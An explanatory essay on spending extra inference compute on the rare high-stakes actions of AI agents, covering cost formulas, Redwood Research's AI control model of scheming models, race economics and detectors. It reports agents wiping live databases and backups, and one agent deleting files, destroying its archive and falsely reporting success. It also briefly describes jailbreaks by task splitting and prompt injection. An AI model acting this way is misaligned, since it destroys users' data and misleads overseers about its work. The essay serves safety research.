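# Spending Extra Compute on the Safety of High-Stakes AI Actions

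## The proposal: pay heavily for safety on a few actions

Inference-time safety measures make an AI system safer by spending more computation while it is in use. For example, a model might reason for longer before it answers, or a second model might check its plan. These measures cost money every time they run, and the most thorough can make a decision a hundred times more expensive. Few companies could afford that for everything their AI systems do. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Ozzie Gooen (2026) proposed paying that much only for the small fraction of tasks where a failure would be catastrophic.

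### Inference, tokens, agents and actions

Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by using tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust its numerical parameters until it produces useful text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as the process in which an AI generates outputs from a given input. Inference-time compute is the computation used to run a model after it has been trained.

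Compute is usually counted in tokens, which OpenAI describes as small units of information that its models process and generate. In text, a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Customers pay more for each token a model writes than for each token it reads. For many current models, the written tokens include reasoning tokens, which are text the model writes to itself before it answers or acts. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers have found that letting models produce more reasoning tokens improves results, especially in mathematics, software engineering and science.

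An agent is an AI model that uses tools to act, for example by running commands or sending messages. It repeatedly reads its instructions and the record so far, writes some reasoning, calls a tool and reads the result. Each tool call is one action. Most actions, such as opening a file or searching a folder, are routine, and mistakes in them are easy to fix. A high-stakes action is one where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, such as deleting customer records.

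Developers can work on safety during training or while the system runs. Bengio and colleagues describe some safeguards as "baked into the model parameters", such as those created by filtering the training data or rewarding the model for refusing dangerous requests. The developer does this work once, and it affects every later use. Other safeguards operate while the system runs, such as a filter on the model's outputs or a program that monitors its reasoning. These take extra compute on each use, but an operator can switch them on for one action and off for the next, which isn't possible with trained-in habits. The two stages overlap in places, since a model reasons well at length while running only if it has been trained to do so.

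### Gooen's argument

A safety tax is the extra cost or lost usefulness that a safety measure brings. The standard objection to measures with a large tax is that a company using one must charge more or offer less than a rival without it, so the company loses customers and the measure disappears from the market. Bengio and colleagues call the general pattern, in which companies cut more and more precautions to gain a competitive advantage, a race to the bottom. If the objection holds, research on methods with a large safety tax has little practical use, even if the methods work well.

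Gooen replies that the objection assumes every action gets the same proportion of extra compute. The operator could instead reserve the extra compute for actions that could have catastrophic consequences. Using 100 times the usual compute on 0.1% of the work would add roughly 10% to the total, and Gooen expects that covering less than 1% of tasks this way may capture much or most of the available safety benefit. Whether a developer would accept even a 10% increase depends on how much usefulness it is willing to give up.

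The proposal still requires a way to find that 1%. One way is to get better at judging which tasks are critical. Gooen thinks some of these judgments are easy, such as ranking building and deploying the most advanced AI models high, and ranking migrating a large company's database above migrating a local one. Pricing would also help. If a vendor charged a hundred times the normal rate for a more robust agent, customers would probably save it for their most important cases. The other way is to rearrange the work so that the critical part happens in one small place. Companies already do this with money when they give a few trusted employees access to the bank account and make everyone else file a request.

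Gooen thinks this would lead to a market with several grades of agent, including expensive ones that sell on reliability. Some of the extra price would pay for inference-time measures, including those from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI models safely even when they may be untrustworthy. Some could pay for different models that are more heavily vetted or designed for transparency. Gooen also raises the possibility that a government might reserve certain decisions in AI development for approved agents, but admits that this could go badly. Developers could also use the expensive agents' judgements to train the ordinary ones, which would extend some of the benefit beyond the selected tasks.

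Gooen raises two objections. The first is that all this is obvious. People already spend more on safety where more is at stake, and AI companies already sell different models and levels of effort for different tasks. Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million input tokens and GPT-6 Astra at 10 dollars, a hundredfold range within one company. But customers pay the higher prices to get harder work done. Paying a hundred times more to have the same work done more safely is less familiar, so the price range is only weak evidence that people would do it.

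The second, more serious objection is that risk may be spread so widely across tasks that no small set of them contains most of it. Gooen doubts this would be true given decent efforts to concentrate the risk, but offers no measurements. The proposal's benefit depends heavily on how concentrated the risk is. If the selected actions carry 80% of the expected harm and the extra measures prevent 90% of that, total expected harm falls by 72%. If harm is spread evenly over compute, the same spending on a thousandth of the compute can prevent at most a thousandth of the harm. At least one kind of spreading is well documented. Bengio and colleagues report that people can get past a model's safeguards by breaking a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and asking for each in a separate conversation. None of the pieces would stand out as high-stakes.

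### The arithmetic of a concentrated tax

Take all the compute that an organisation's agents would use without extra safety measures, and call it 1. Let *s* be the share of it that the selected actions would normally use. The multiplier *m* is the compute spent on an action with its safety measures, divided by the compute it would need without them. The actions outside the selection still cost 1 − *s*, while the selected ones now cost *sm*. The new total is

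(1 − *s*) + *sm* = 1 + *s*(*m* − 1),

so the overhead, the increase over the original bill, is *s*(*m* − 1). With *m* = 100 and *s* = 0.1%, that gives 0.001 × 99, or 9.9%, which is Gooen's "roughly" 10%. Other values look like this:

| Multiplier *m* | *s* = 0.01% | *s* = 0.1% | *s* = 1% | *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 9.9% | 99% | 990% |
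| 1,000 | 9.99% | 99.9% | 999% | 9,990% |

Rearranging the formula gives *m* = 1 + *B*/*s* as the largest multiplier that a fixed overhead *B* can support. An organisation willing to use 10% more compute can apply a multiplier of 101 to a thousandth of its compute, but only 11 to a hundredth. Harmless actions selected by mistake also count towards *s*, so careless selection reduces the multiplier the organisation can use. Examining every action to select a few takes further compute, which the formula does not include.

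The share in the formula has to be a share of compute rather than of actions, because actions differ greatly in how much compute they use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran agents built on eight models through 500 real software problems, four times each, and recorded how the agents used tokens. At every round, the agent's software fed the whole conversation so far back into the model. Providers steeply discount text that a model has recently processed (cached input), but in a detailed breakdown for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, there was so much of it that it was still the largest part of the bill. This baseline cost rose slowly, with spikes on top of it when the agent opened a new file or ran a set of tests.

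Late actions can thus cost far more than early ones, and a dangerous command often comes late, after a long investigation. The price page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a leading 2026 model, lists 1 dollar per million cached input tokens and 50 dollars per million output tokens, with surcharges once the input passes 272,000 tokens. A step that rereads 30,000 cached tokens and writes 400 new ones costs 5 cents. With a history of 300,000 cached tokens, the same step costs about 63 cents. If one action in a thousand is selected and each normally costs five times the average, *s* is 0.5%, and a hundredfold multiplier adds 49.5% to the bill, compared with 9.9% if the selected actions cost the average. If they cost a fifth of the average, it adds about 2%.

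An operator can calculate last month's *s* from its logs, but forecasting *s* is harder. When Bai and colleagues asked models to estimate their own token use before starting a task, the estimates correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low. A cheap trial run does better. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), one trial run costing eleven cents predicted an agent's spending on a new task, under other descriptions of the task and other effort settings, with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without any measurement.

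The relative overhead also depends on whose compute is counted in the total. In a session of 100 steps that would otherwise use equal compute, one action that uses a hundred times the usual amount nearly doubles the total. For a company that runs 100,000 such steps, the same action adds about 0.1%. Even a 10% overhead is modest compared with the variation in cost that users of agents already tolerate. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four attempts at the same problem generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

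### An agent at a payments database

Suppose an agent is about to migrate a company's production database of payments. This means changing the structure of the live database that customers' transactions depend on, for example by splitting one table into two. If the migration goes wrong, the company may lose the record of who has paid whom.

Agents have already destroyed live databases. In July 2026, a developer gave a Claude Opus 5 agent direct access to the database behind a personal website, and within ten minutes the agent had wiped all 22 tables (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The agent had run a seemingly harmless command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch copy, known as a shadow database, and the agent supplied the address of the live one. Prisma, the maker of the tool,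 explains that it wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, suffered more in April, when an agent deleted its production database and the backups in a single call. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

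Some of the best protection against such accidents uses hardly any compute. Antipov recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default and human confirmation before any command that deletes data. Any operator should start with these measures. The payments migration is harder because it must eventually change the live database, so somebody has to grant write access and then make sure the action is right.

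If an ordinary step of this agent costs 5 cents, as in the calculation above with 30,000 tokens of history, a multiplier of 100 gives the migration a budget of 5 dollars.

At the same prices, 5 dollars pays for 100,000 output tokens, so the agent could write a novel's length of reasoning about the migration before starting it. It could write thirty alternative scripts of 2,000 tokens each for about 4 dollars and spend the rest on a verifier to pick the safest. A verifier is a model, test or program that judges whether an output is acceptable. Several other models could vote on the plan, or two could argue for and against it in front of a third. One model could critique the script line by line while another tries to prove mathematically that the script leaves every payment amount unchanged. A classifier could screen the material the agent has read for prompt injection, which means instructions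 hidden in a document or web page to divert an agent from its user's task. The agent could also rehearse the migration on a copy of the database and prepare a way to undo it. Alternatively, the company could spend the 5 dollars on five minutes of an engineer's time, at 60 dollars an hour.

A compute budget this large is useful only if the methods keep improving as they use more compute. The essay *The Sweet Lesson* argues that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute in this way. It draws on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods which exploit growing computation tend to beat methods built on human insight. One of the essay's examples is debate between AI models, since a longer and deeper debate should give more confidence in the outcome. The result that such a procedure would approach with unlimited compute must also be safe.

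Using more tokens does not meet that demand by itself. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Those agents had not set out to spend extra on checking, and some attempts probably cost more because they were going badly, so the result doesn't show whether deliberate safety measures work. But it does mean that the 5 dollars has to be spent according to a plan.

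## What developers will pay: Redwood Research's model of safety and usefulness

A 10% compute overhead is practical only if a developer agrees to it. Redwood Research, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, has a simple model of how AI developers make that decision. The organisation investigates risks from powerful AI and advises governments and AI companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, on reducing them. It introduced AI control, the study of how developers can avoid catastrophe when using an AI model they don't trust, even if the model works against them.

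### Better techniques or a larger budget

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, its safety budget, to make an AI deployment safer. The developer adopts the measures that add the most safety per unit of usefulness lost.

Someone who wants a safer deployment can develop better techniques, which provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or get the developer to give up more usefulness. A developer willing to give up a little more might add another safety measure, while one willing to give up much more might not deploy a model whose risks it can't reduce.

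Concentrated spending is a better technique in this sense because it fits a compute-heavy measure into an existing budget. With the earlier figures, applying a measure that multiplies compute by 100 to the selected 0.1% of compute prevents 72% of the expected harm and adds 9.9% to total compute. Applying it everywhere would prevent 90% but add 9,900%, so the concentrated version prevents 800 times as much expected harm per unit of added compute.

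### What safety and usefulness mean

Redwood Research defines safety and usefulness in several ways. In one, safety is the probability that the developer's own AI doesn't cause a catastrophe by acting against the developer's intentions, and usefulness is the probability that other people don't cause one. This definition fits a developer that wants a powerful AI partly to protect against someone else's. Extra checks reduce the danger from the developer's own AI, but if they slow the developer down, they may increase the danger from others.

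Control researchers often use a second definition, based on whether the model is scheming, meaning that it secretly works towards its own goals. Safety is how well the developer can expect things to go if the model is scheming, and usefulness is how well they can expect things to go if it isn't. For the agent at the payments database, safety depends on how much damage a scheming agent could do despite the checks, and usefulness depends on how much work a non-scheming agent would get done under them.

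A third option measures usefulness as effective serial speed. This is the developer's rate of progress towards its goals, relative to the rate it would achieve if it ignored the danger from its own AI. Redwood's example is a safety precaution that hinders the developer as much as a 20% slowdown of all its resources, both compute and staff. At that speed, a year's work takes 15 months. The unit is convenient because it puts computing bills, waiting and staff time on one scale. It doesn't measure the harm from a three-month delay, so the developer has to estimate that separately.

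### Developers who share the concern, and developers who don't

The model fits best when the developer shares the values and beliefs of the people who want more safety, but is in a hurry. Redwood Research calls this the "rushed reasonable developer". Such a company might have a competitor one year behind and think that letting it catch up would be disastrous. Pressing the company to spend more on safety would be a mistake even by the standards of the people pressing, because it has already weighed the risks as they would. Better techniques would help it, and so would anything that eases the hurry. Redwood Research includes progress in capabilities here, since a more powerful developer can spend more on safety. Capability progress helps less in practice because advances leak to rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

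In the other case, "limited political will", the developer gives these risks a much lower priority than the people trying to influence it do. Usefulness then means whatever the developer wants, and safety means what those people want. The model still works if they can negotiate directly. For example, employees who threaten to quit might get the company to accept changes up to some total cost. If the employees choose the changes, they will pick the ones that reduce risk the most for that cost, and they can check from inside that the company keeps its word. Evidence can also persuade the developer to accept a higher total cost if it shares the values of the people trying to influence it and only doubts the danger.

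The model fails when the developer tries to satisfy someone with a different idea of safety. A company worried about criticism from poorly informed staff will choose whatever calms them with the least sacrifice. If outside assessors examine the company, it will work on what the assessors can justify to their own audience. Legislators have to pick countermeasures in advance, based partly on what outsiders can verify, while companies lobby to change the text.

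Redwood Research thinks a legal limit on the yearly risk of an AI takeover is implausible, although it might seem to avoid the problem by letting companies choose the least burdensome way to comply. It expects companies to impose takeover risks of around 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than argue over the exact figure. If a company did meet the limit, the risk assessment would probably be inaccurate.

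Under this kind of pressure, a measure's chances depend on its cost, how easy it is to explain and verify, and who happens to like it. Concentrated spending can be easy to explain and verify. For example, a rule that agents must rehearse every production migration on a copy is easy to state, and an auditor can check the records. However, the operator decides which actions count as high-stakes, so a company that only wants to look careful could list a few actions that were never very dangerous and spend heavily on those. A rule that covered every action would cost more but make this harder to do.

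### How small the budget might be

*Ten people on the inside*, an essay by Redwood researcher Shlegeris (2025), imagines a particularly small budget. In it, a company pays lip service to AI risk but employs ten people who are concerned about it, and they might control 3% of the company's compute. People who replied to the essay argued for 1%, since ten people would be about 1% of the researchers, or 0.3%, since the company would value their work less than other research.

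If the whole of such a budget went on extra compute for selected actions, it would support these multipliers, with the budget expressed as a share of the agents' normal compute:

| Budget | Selected share 0.01% | Selected share 0.1% | Selected share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 31 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 101 | 11 | 2 |
| 3% | 301 | 31 | 4 |

Even a 1% compute budget therefore allows a hundredfold multiplier, provided that the team can identify the right 0.01% of the compute to apply it to. The table overstates the compute available for this, because the ten people also need compute for research and for gathering evidence of risk. But agents may use only part of a company's compute, and 3% of the company's total would then be a larger percentage of what the agents use.

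Compute may not be the tightest limit on safety measures. Shlegeris expects the company to remove any measure that makes other people's work harder. Someone objected in reply that almost every useful measure does this, with the possible exception of monitoring that runs afterward while the work continues. Most measures proposed for the payments migration have to finish before the agent acts, so they make somebody wait.

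### Compute cost and delay

An agent that reasons a hundred times longer before acting costs more and takes longer, because it writes tokens one at a time. Fifty copies drafting scripts in parallel can use just as much compute but finish about as soon as one copy would. For the payments migration, 5 dollars buys 100,000 tokens. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, a single chain of reasoning that long takes nearly 17 minutes, while fifty parallel drafts of 2,000 tokens each take 20 seconds, plus the time to choose between them.

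Delay is calculated the same way as compute. If the selected actions normally take up 0.1% of the working time and each now takes a hundred times as long, the work takes 9.9% longer. This is a 9% loss of speed, almost half of the 20% in Redwood's example. If the extra work runs in parallel and the selected actions take only twice as long, the work takes 0.1% longer. The delay is smaller if other agents can keep working in the meantime, and larger if they are all waiting for the new database.

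Even perfectly parallel work slows a developer down if it takes chips away from research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this slowdown in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), where capability research, safety research and customers share one pool of compute. In the model, the pace of capability research is proportional to (*xK*)^*ε*, where *K* is the lab's total compute, *x* is the share that goes to capability research and *ε* is assumed to be one half. Halving *x* therefore reduces the pace to 1/√2, or about 71%, of its previous level, instead of 50%.

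With the same exponent, a 10% overhead on all of a lab's research compute slows research by about 5%. A lab willing to accept a 20% slowdown could add an overhead of 56%. If research speed depended more strongly on compute than the exponent assumes, the same overhead would slow research more.

The calendar delay is even smaller because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs at full speed take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving their research compute extends this only to 22.1 months. Under the same formula, a 10% overhead would add about 16 days.

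Whether 16 days is a lot depends on the developer's lead. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by how much time political will makes available for safety. That time ranges from ten years under strong international cooperation to between two and nine months when a leading company uses its own lead. Sixteen days is about a quarter of a two-month lead and 6% of a nine-month one.

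### Competition and spending on safety

The competitive objection to expensive safety measures assumes that spending on responsible development adds less to speed than other spending would. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) states this assumption explicitly. It is probably false for some high-stakes actions. Keeping a customer's payments database intact is worth far more than 5 dollars to that customer, so a vendor can charge for the extra checks. The objection is stronger for failures that mostly hurt people other than the developer and its customers.

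Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^*α* · *p*^(−*θ*),

where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of compute spent on each, and *A* and *B* show how productive that compute is. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, while a disaster costs everyone. The exponent *θ* says how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, so a high *θ* means a large safety tax. When the authors solved the model numerically, developers with a low *θ* kept safety high even when they were evenly matched. With a high *θ*, close rivals cut corners.

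This result favours concentration, which mainly raises *A*, the safety obtained from a given amount of compute. But concentration lowers *θ* only if the share of actions that need the extra compute stays small as agents become more capable. That share will grow if companies trust better agents with more dangerous work.

Cheaper compute doesn't necessarily help either. A developer that multiplies its spending on both safety and performance by *c* multiplies its safety by *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). Jensen and colleagues found that, among identical developers, a fall in the price of compute makes a disaster less likely only when *θ* is below *α*/*β*. When *θ* is above that, the improvement in performance reduces safety by more than the extra safety spending increases it.

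Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Gan expresses the risk as cumulative hazard *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers *H* by at least 0.083. If the labs decided together, the threshold would be 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the prize, because a lab that slows down alone loses some of its chance of winning. The rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

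By that standard, a lab should accept the 16-day delay if the safety measures and the delay together lower *H* by about 0.044. Gan's main scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe, or an *H* of 1.39, so the lab would need to remove about 3% of the danger from its own models. If it put the chance at 25%, and nothing else in the calculation changed, it would need to remove 15%. A lab that put the chance below about 4% would refuse the delay even if the measures removed all the danger from its models.

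Concentration therefore answers the competitive objection for labs that take the danger seriously. Labs that consider it remote will pay for extra checks only where customers want them or where the checks cost almost nothing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose at each moment how fast to develop. Gan summarises a similar finding from the paper, that perpetual racing can be sustained when risk is low but not when it is high.

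How much a lab will give up for safety may also change during the race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed.

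Unlike long testing before release, concentrated checks on individual actions don't delay deployment, so a firm can adopt them without giving a competitor time to deploy first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled two firms deciding whether to deploy now or test first. When the first to deploy gains a larger share of the market, both may deploy too early, even if waiting would earn them more in total.

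Cheaper safety can lead labs to race more. When Gan made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would have fallen from 75% to 63% if the labs had kept the same pace. But they raised the share of compute they spent on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk fell only to 66%. Labs that save money by concentrating their safety spending could do the same. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would not prevent this, since it provides for safety audits but does not limit the pace of development.

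## Finding the actions that deserve the extra compute

An operator that wants to concentrate extra compute on high-stakes actions has to identify them before they happen. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Claude classified only 0.8% of the calls as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 coding-agent actions left the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent may work freely.

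Neither figure counts high-stakes actions exactly. Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails to customers are harmless. A botched change to the payments database might count as reversible because backups exist, even if restoring them shut the business for a day. Anthropic also saw each call in isolation and couldn't always tell real work from tests, and several of the riskiest-looking groups of calls appeared to be security evaluations. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share of high-stakes actions may rise as agents take on more work in fields such as finance.

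Gooen's description of the critical tasks is even less precise. When a reader asked what the "top n%" was a percentage of, Gooen answered with an example, saying that robustness matters a great deal when an agent handles a production database, and even more if the database represents American nuclear weapons programs. A program that has to sort thousands of actions an hour needs a more definite criterion.

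### Why false alarms dominate the bill

Recall, *r*, is the share of truly high-stakes actions that a detector catches. The false alarm rate, *q*, is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Let *f* be the share of compute that truly high-stakes actions would normally use, and let *d* be the cost of running the detector on everything, as a fraction of the original bill. The detector then selects *f·r* of the compute correctly and (1 − *f*)·*q* by mistake. Each selected unit costs an extra *m* − 1, so the overhead is

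*d* + [*f·r* + (1 − *f*)·*q*](*m* − 1).

This estimate uses Anthropic's 0.8% as *f*, assumes that irreversible actions use as much compute as other actions, and leaves out the detector's own compute. At a multiplier of 100, perfect selection adds 79% to total compute, compared with 10% in Gooen's example, where the selected share was 0.1%. Even a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate raises the increase to about 560%. Correct selections account for 71 percentage points of that and false alarms for 491, because harmless actions are 124 times as common as high-stakes ones.

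Some real detectors perform at about this level. A cyberattack detector in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) caught 93.1% of harmful passages while flagging 5.44% of harmless sessions.

With recall fixed at 90% and the multiplier at 100, the overhead looks like this:

| False alarm rate *q* | *f* = 0.8% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 19% |
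| 1% | 169% | 108% |
| 5% | 562% | 503% |

Covering rare dangers takes little extra compute only if the false alarm rate is also low. At a false alarm rate of 5%, making high-stakes actions eight times rarer lowers the overhead only from 562% to 503%. *StepShield* (2026) measured the same pattern in a monitor that runs a free text-matching check on every step and passes unclear steps to a language model. The monitor passed on between 25.1% and 26.9% of steps as the rate of rogue behaviour varied from 1% to 20%, because the share depended on how complicated the harmless steps looked.

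An operator can spend less compute on false alarms by giving larger multipliers to higher-ranked actions instead of using one multiplier for everything flagged. Suppose its detector flags actions that use 5.8% of its compute. A hundredfold multiplier on all of them adds 574%. If the highest-ranked 0.1% gets a multiplier of 100, the next 0.7% gets 10 and the remaining 5% gets 2, the addition is 9.9% + 6.3% + 5%, or about 21%. Most false alarms then get only twice the usual compute, but so does a dangerous action near the bottom of the ranking.

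In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated graded scrutiny of this kind. For each proposed action, their controller multiplies the estimated probability of failure by the estimated consequence. It then picks the measure that minimizes the remaining expected harm plus a penalty for using the measure. The simulation assumes that a check leaves 42% of failures in place, a trial run in a sandbox leaves 15%, and human approval leaves 4%. When the gate ranked actions by the probability of failure alone, 14.75% of the 20-step runs contained a seriously harmful failure. Graded scrutiny reduced this to 7.02% with the same compute.

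A simpler rule did slightly better. It ranked actions by probability times consequence and gave the top ones the strongest measure available, which cut the figure to 5.82% but sent 45% more actions to people. When the controller could use only checks, regardless of the action, the figure rose to 15.53%. These results compare ways of allocating scrutiny and are not evidence that the measures themselves work. The simulated agents were also unusually dangerous, since 14% of their actions were irreversible.

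### Judging consequences before the work starts

The detector that needs the least compute is a fixed list of dangerous tools. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. The lowest class, which includes read-only tools, held 62.1% of them, and the highest held 21.5%. A program can look up a tool's class without running a model, so *d* is close to zero. But when Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack, their gate would have stopped to ask permission at 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 22%. Some of those calls may well have deserved a closer look, but using a hundred times the compute on 22% of all calls would increase total compute by more than 2,000%.

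A tool's name also leaves out the context in which the tool is used. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SABER* that resetting a database can be routine in development and catastrophic in production. They gave 13 models 716 coding tasks with hazards built into the project files or the available commands, and even the best-performing model did something harmful in more than 54% of runs. Agents therefore can't be relied on to notice the stakes themselves. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task whose instructions switched abruptly from archiving one file to permanently deleting every file in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted the files without asking, destroyed the archive it had just made and reported success.

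He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, used a separate small language model to judge what would happen if a task went wrong. They worked mainly with SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real bug reports from open-source software, and gave each task a severity label:

- 0 for failures in things like formatting, documentation or log messages.
- 1 for contained faults, such as a wrong return value or a crash in an unusual case.
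- 2 for failures such as silent data corruption, security bypasses, irreversible deletion and faulty migrations.

The payments migration would get a 2. The labels seem to track something programmers care about, since the software's maintainers had copied the fix into older versions for 8.3% of tasks labelled 0, 20.6% of those labelled 1 and 41.9% of those labelled 2.

An ideal scheduler accounts for both the severity of a failure and how much extra compute would help prevent it. Let *w* be the weight of a task's consequences and Δ the marginal gain, the amount by which extra compute raises the probability of success. The extra compute then lowers the expected harm from failure by *w*Δ. If every upgrade uses the same amount of compute, the best use of a fixed compute budget is to upgrade the tasks with the largest *w*Δ. A task with a weight of 1 and a gain of 0.5 scores 0.5, so it should be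 upgraded before a task with a weight of 2 and a gain of 0.1, which scores 0.2.

Schedulers that vary compute between tasks often give more to the harder ones. This worked poorly on the bug reports, where harder tasks tended to gain less from extra compute (difficulty and marginal gain had a correlation of −0.78). He and colleagues measured difficulty by how often 16 public coding systems failed a task. All 16 failed on 76 of the 300 tasks, and extra compute on those tasks was wasted. Difficulty also had almost no relation to severity.

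Reasoning models don't correct for this by themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned only 20.5% longer on the most severe tasks than on the least severe, and the length of Qwen3-8B's reasoning was unrelated to severity.

Marginal gain was nearly impossible to predict from the bug reports. Two language models produced forecasts that correlated with the true values at between −0.07 and +0.05. He et al. therefore built a scheduler that ranks tasks by predicted severity alone.

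To test it, they replayed published results from the 16 systems, using the four weakest as the low-compute option and the four strongest as the high-compute option. Each method could send a quarter of the tasks to the strongest systems. With random selection, 19.4% of the high-consequence tasks succeeded. Ranking by predicted difficulty raised this to 29.0%, and ranking by predicted severity raised it to 51.1%. Success over all tasks hardly changed (18.0% with random selection, 18.4% with severity ranking), so the gain came from moving compute to the high-consequence tasks.

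Stronger systems differ from weaker ones in more than compute, so He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a single model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight attempts at the selected tasks and one attempt at the others. Selecting tasks by severity reduced weighted failures by 18.6% compared with selecting by difficulty, and by about 10% compared with selecting at random. In both experiments, success meant fixing the bug, which improves safety only if a wrong fix would otherwise have gone into use. A company whose tests catch bad fixes would have lost some work but no data.

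As expected, the severity predictor raised many false alarms. It found 39 of the 44 high-consequence bug reports but flagged 84 reports in all. In another collection, only 3 of 399 tasks were high-consequence, and the predictor flagged 19, including all three. If all tasks normally use the same amount of compute, using 100 times as much on only those three would increase total compute by 74%, while doing so on all 19 would increase it by 471%. These figures are close to the hypothetical 79% and 560%.

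Severity ratings also depend on which model judges the tasks and what the software is for. Given the same instructions, a DeepSeek model put 54.7% of the bug reports in the top class, compared with 14.7% for the Qwen model that He and colleagues mainly used. If more than half of the tasks are rated critical, an operator can't concentrate the extra compute on a few. When the researchers described the same software first as a hobby project and then as part of a safety-critical industrial system, the most severe quarter of tasks overlapped by only 36% under one judge and 52% under another. An operator therefore has to include the software's purpose in the predictor's input.

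On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, difficulty was a better guide than severity for allocating extra compute, because the harder problems were the ones that extra compute could solve. Severity became the better guide only when the worst errors were roughly 30 times as harmful as the mildest. Agents' mistakes easily differ by more than that, since deleting a temporary file does almost no harm, while deleting the payments database might cost millions.

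### Probes and staged screening

A predictor that reads every action has to process a lot of text. A probe is a small classifier that avoids this by reusing computation the agent's own model has already done. As a language model processes text, it passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer turns the token into a long list of numbers called activations. The probe takes these activations as input.

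McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could lead to significant harm. The training examples were artificial requests written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The probes use the 8,192 activations for each token at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The simplest probe averages each activation over the whole text, multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. The probe that did best in development has two sets of weights. One rates how high-stakes each token looks, and the other determines how much that token counts. In one request about laundering money, the words "money" and "launder" rated high on both.

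The two-part probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a separate detector with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. The probe therefore uses about a millionth of the compute, and its overall accuracy was comparable to that of detectors with roughly 8 billion parameters. This saving depends on the monitored model having already computed the activations. A company that rents a model from a vendor usually can't see the activations, so it would need the vendor to run the probe.

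The detectors' accuracy is a bigger problem than the compute they use. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model detector caught 55%. With *f* at 0.8% and a multiplier of 100, spending extra compute on every action the probe flags would increase total compute by 132%, and more than half of the high-stakes actions would still get no extra protection. The earlier example, in which total expected harm fell by 72%, assumed perfect detection. The reduction would be 31% with the probe's recall and 40% with the language model's.

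Real use would probably be harder than the test. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the stakes of each case from 1 to 10, and they removed the ambiguous cases, rated 4 to 7, from both the training and the test data. They also removed cases where GPT-4o's rating was uncertain. An agent's actions would include many such cases.

The researchers also balanced the test data so that half of the cases were high-stakes. With that mix and a 1% false alarm rate, about 98% of the cases the probe flags are high-stakes. If only 0.8% of cases are high-stakes, the figure drops to 26%.

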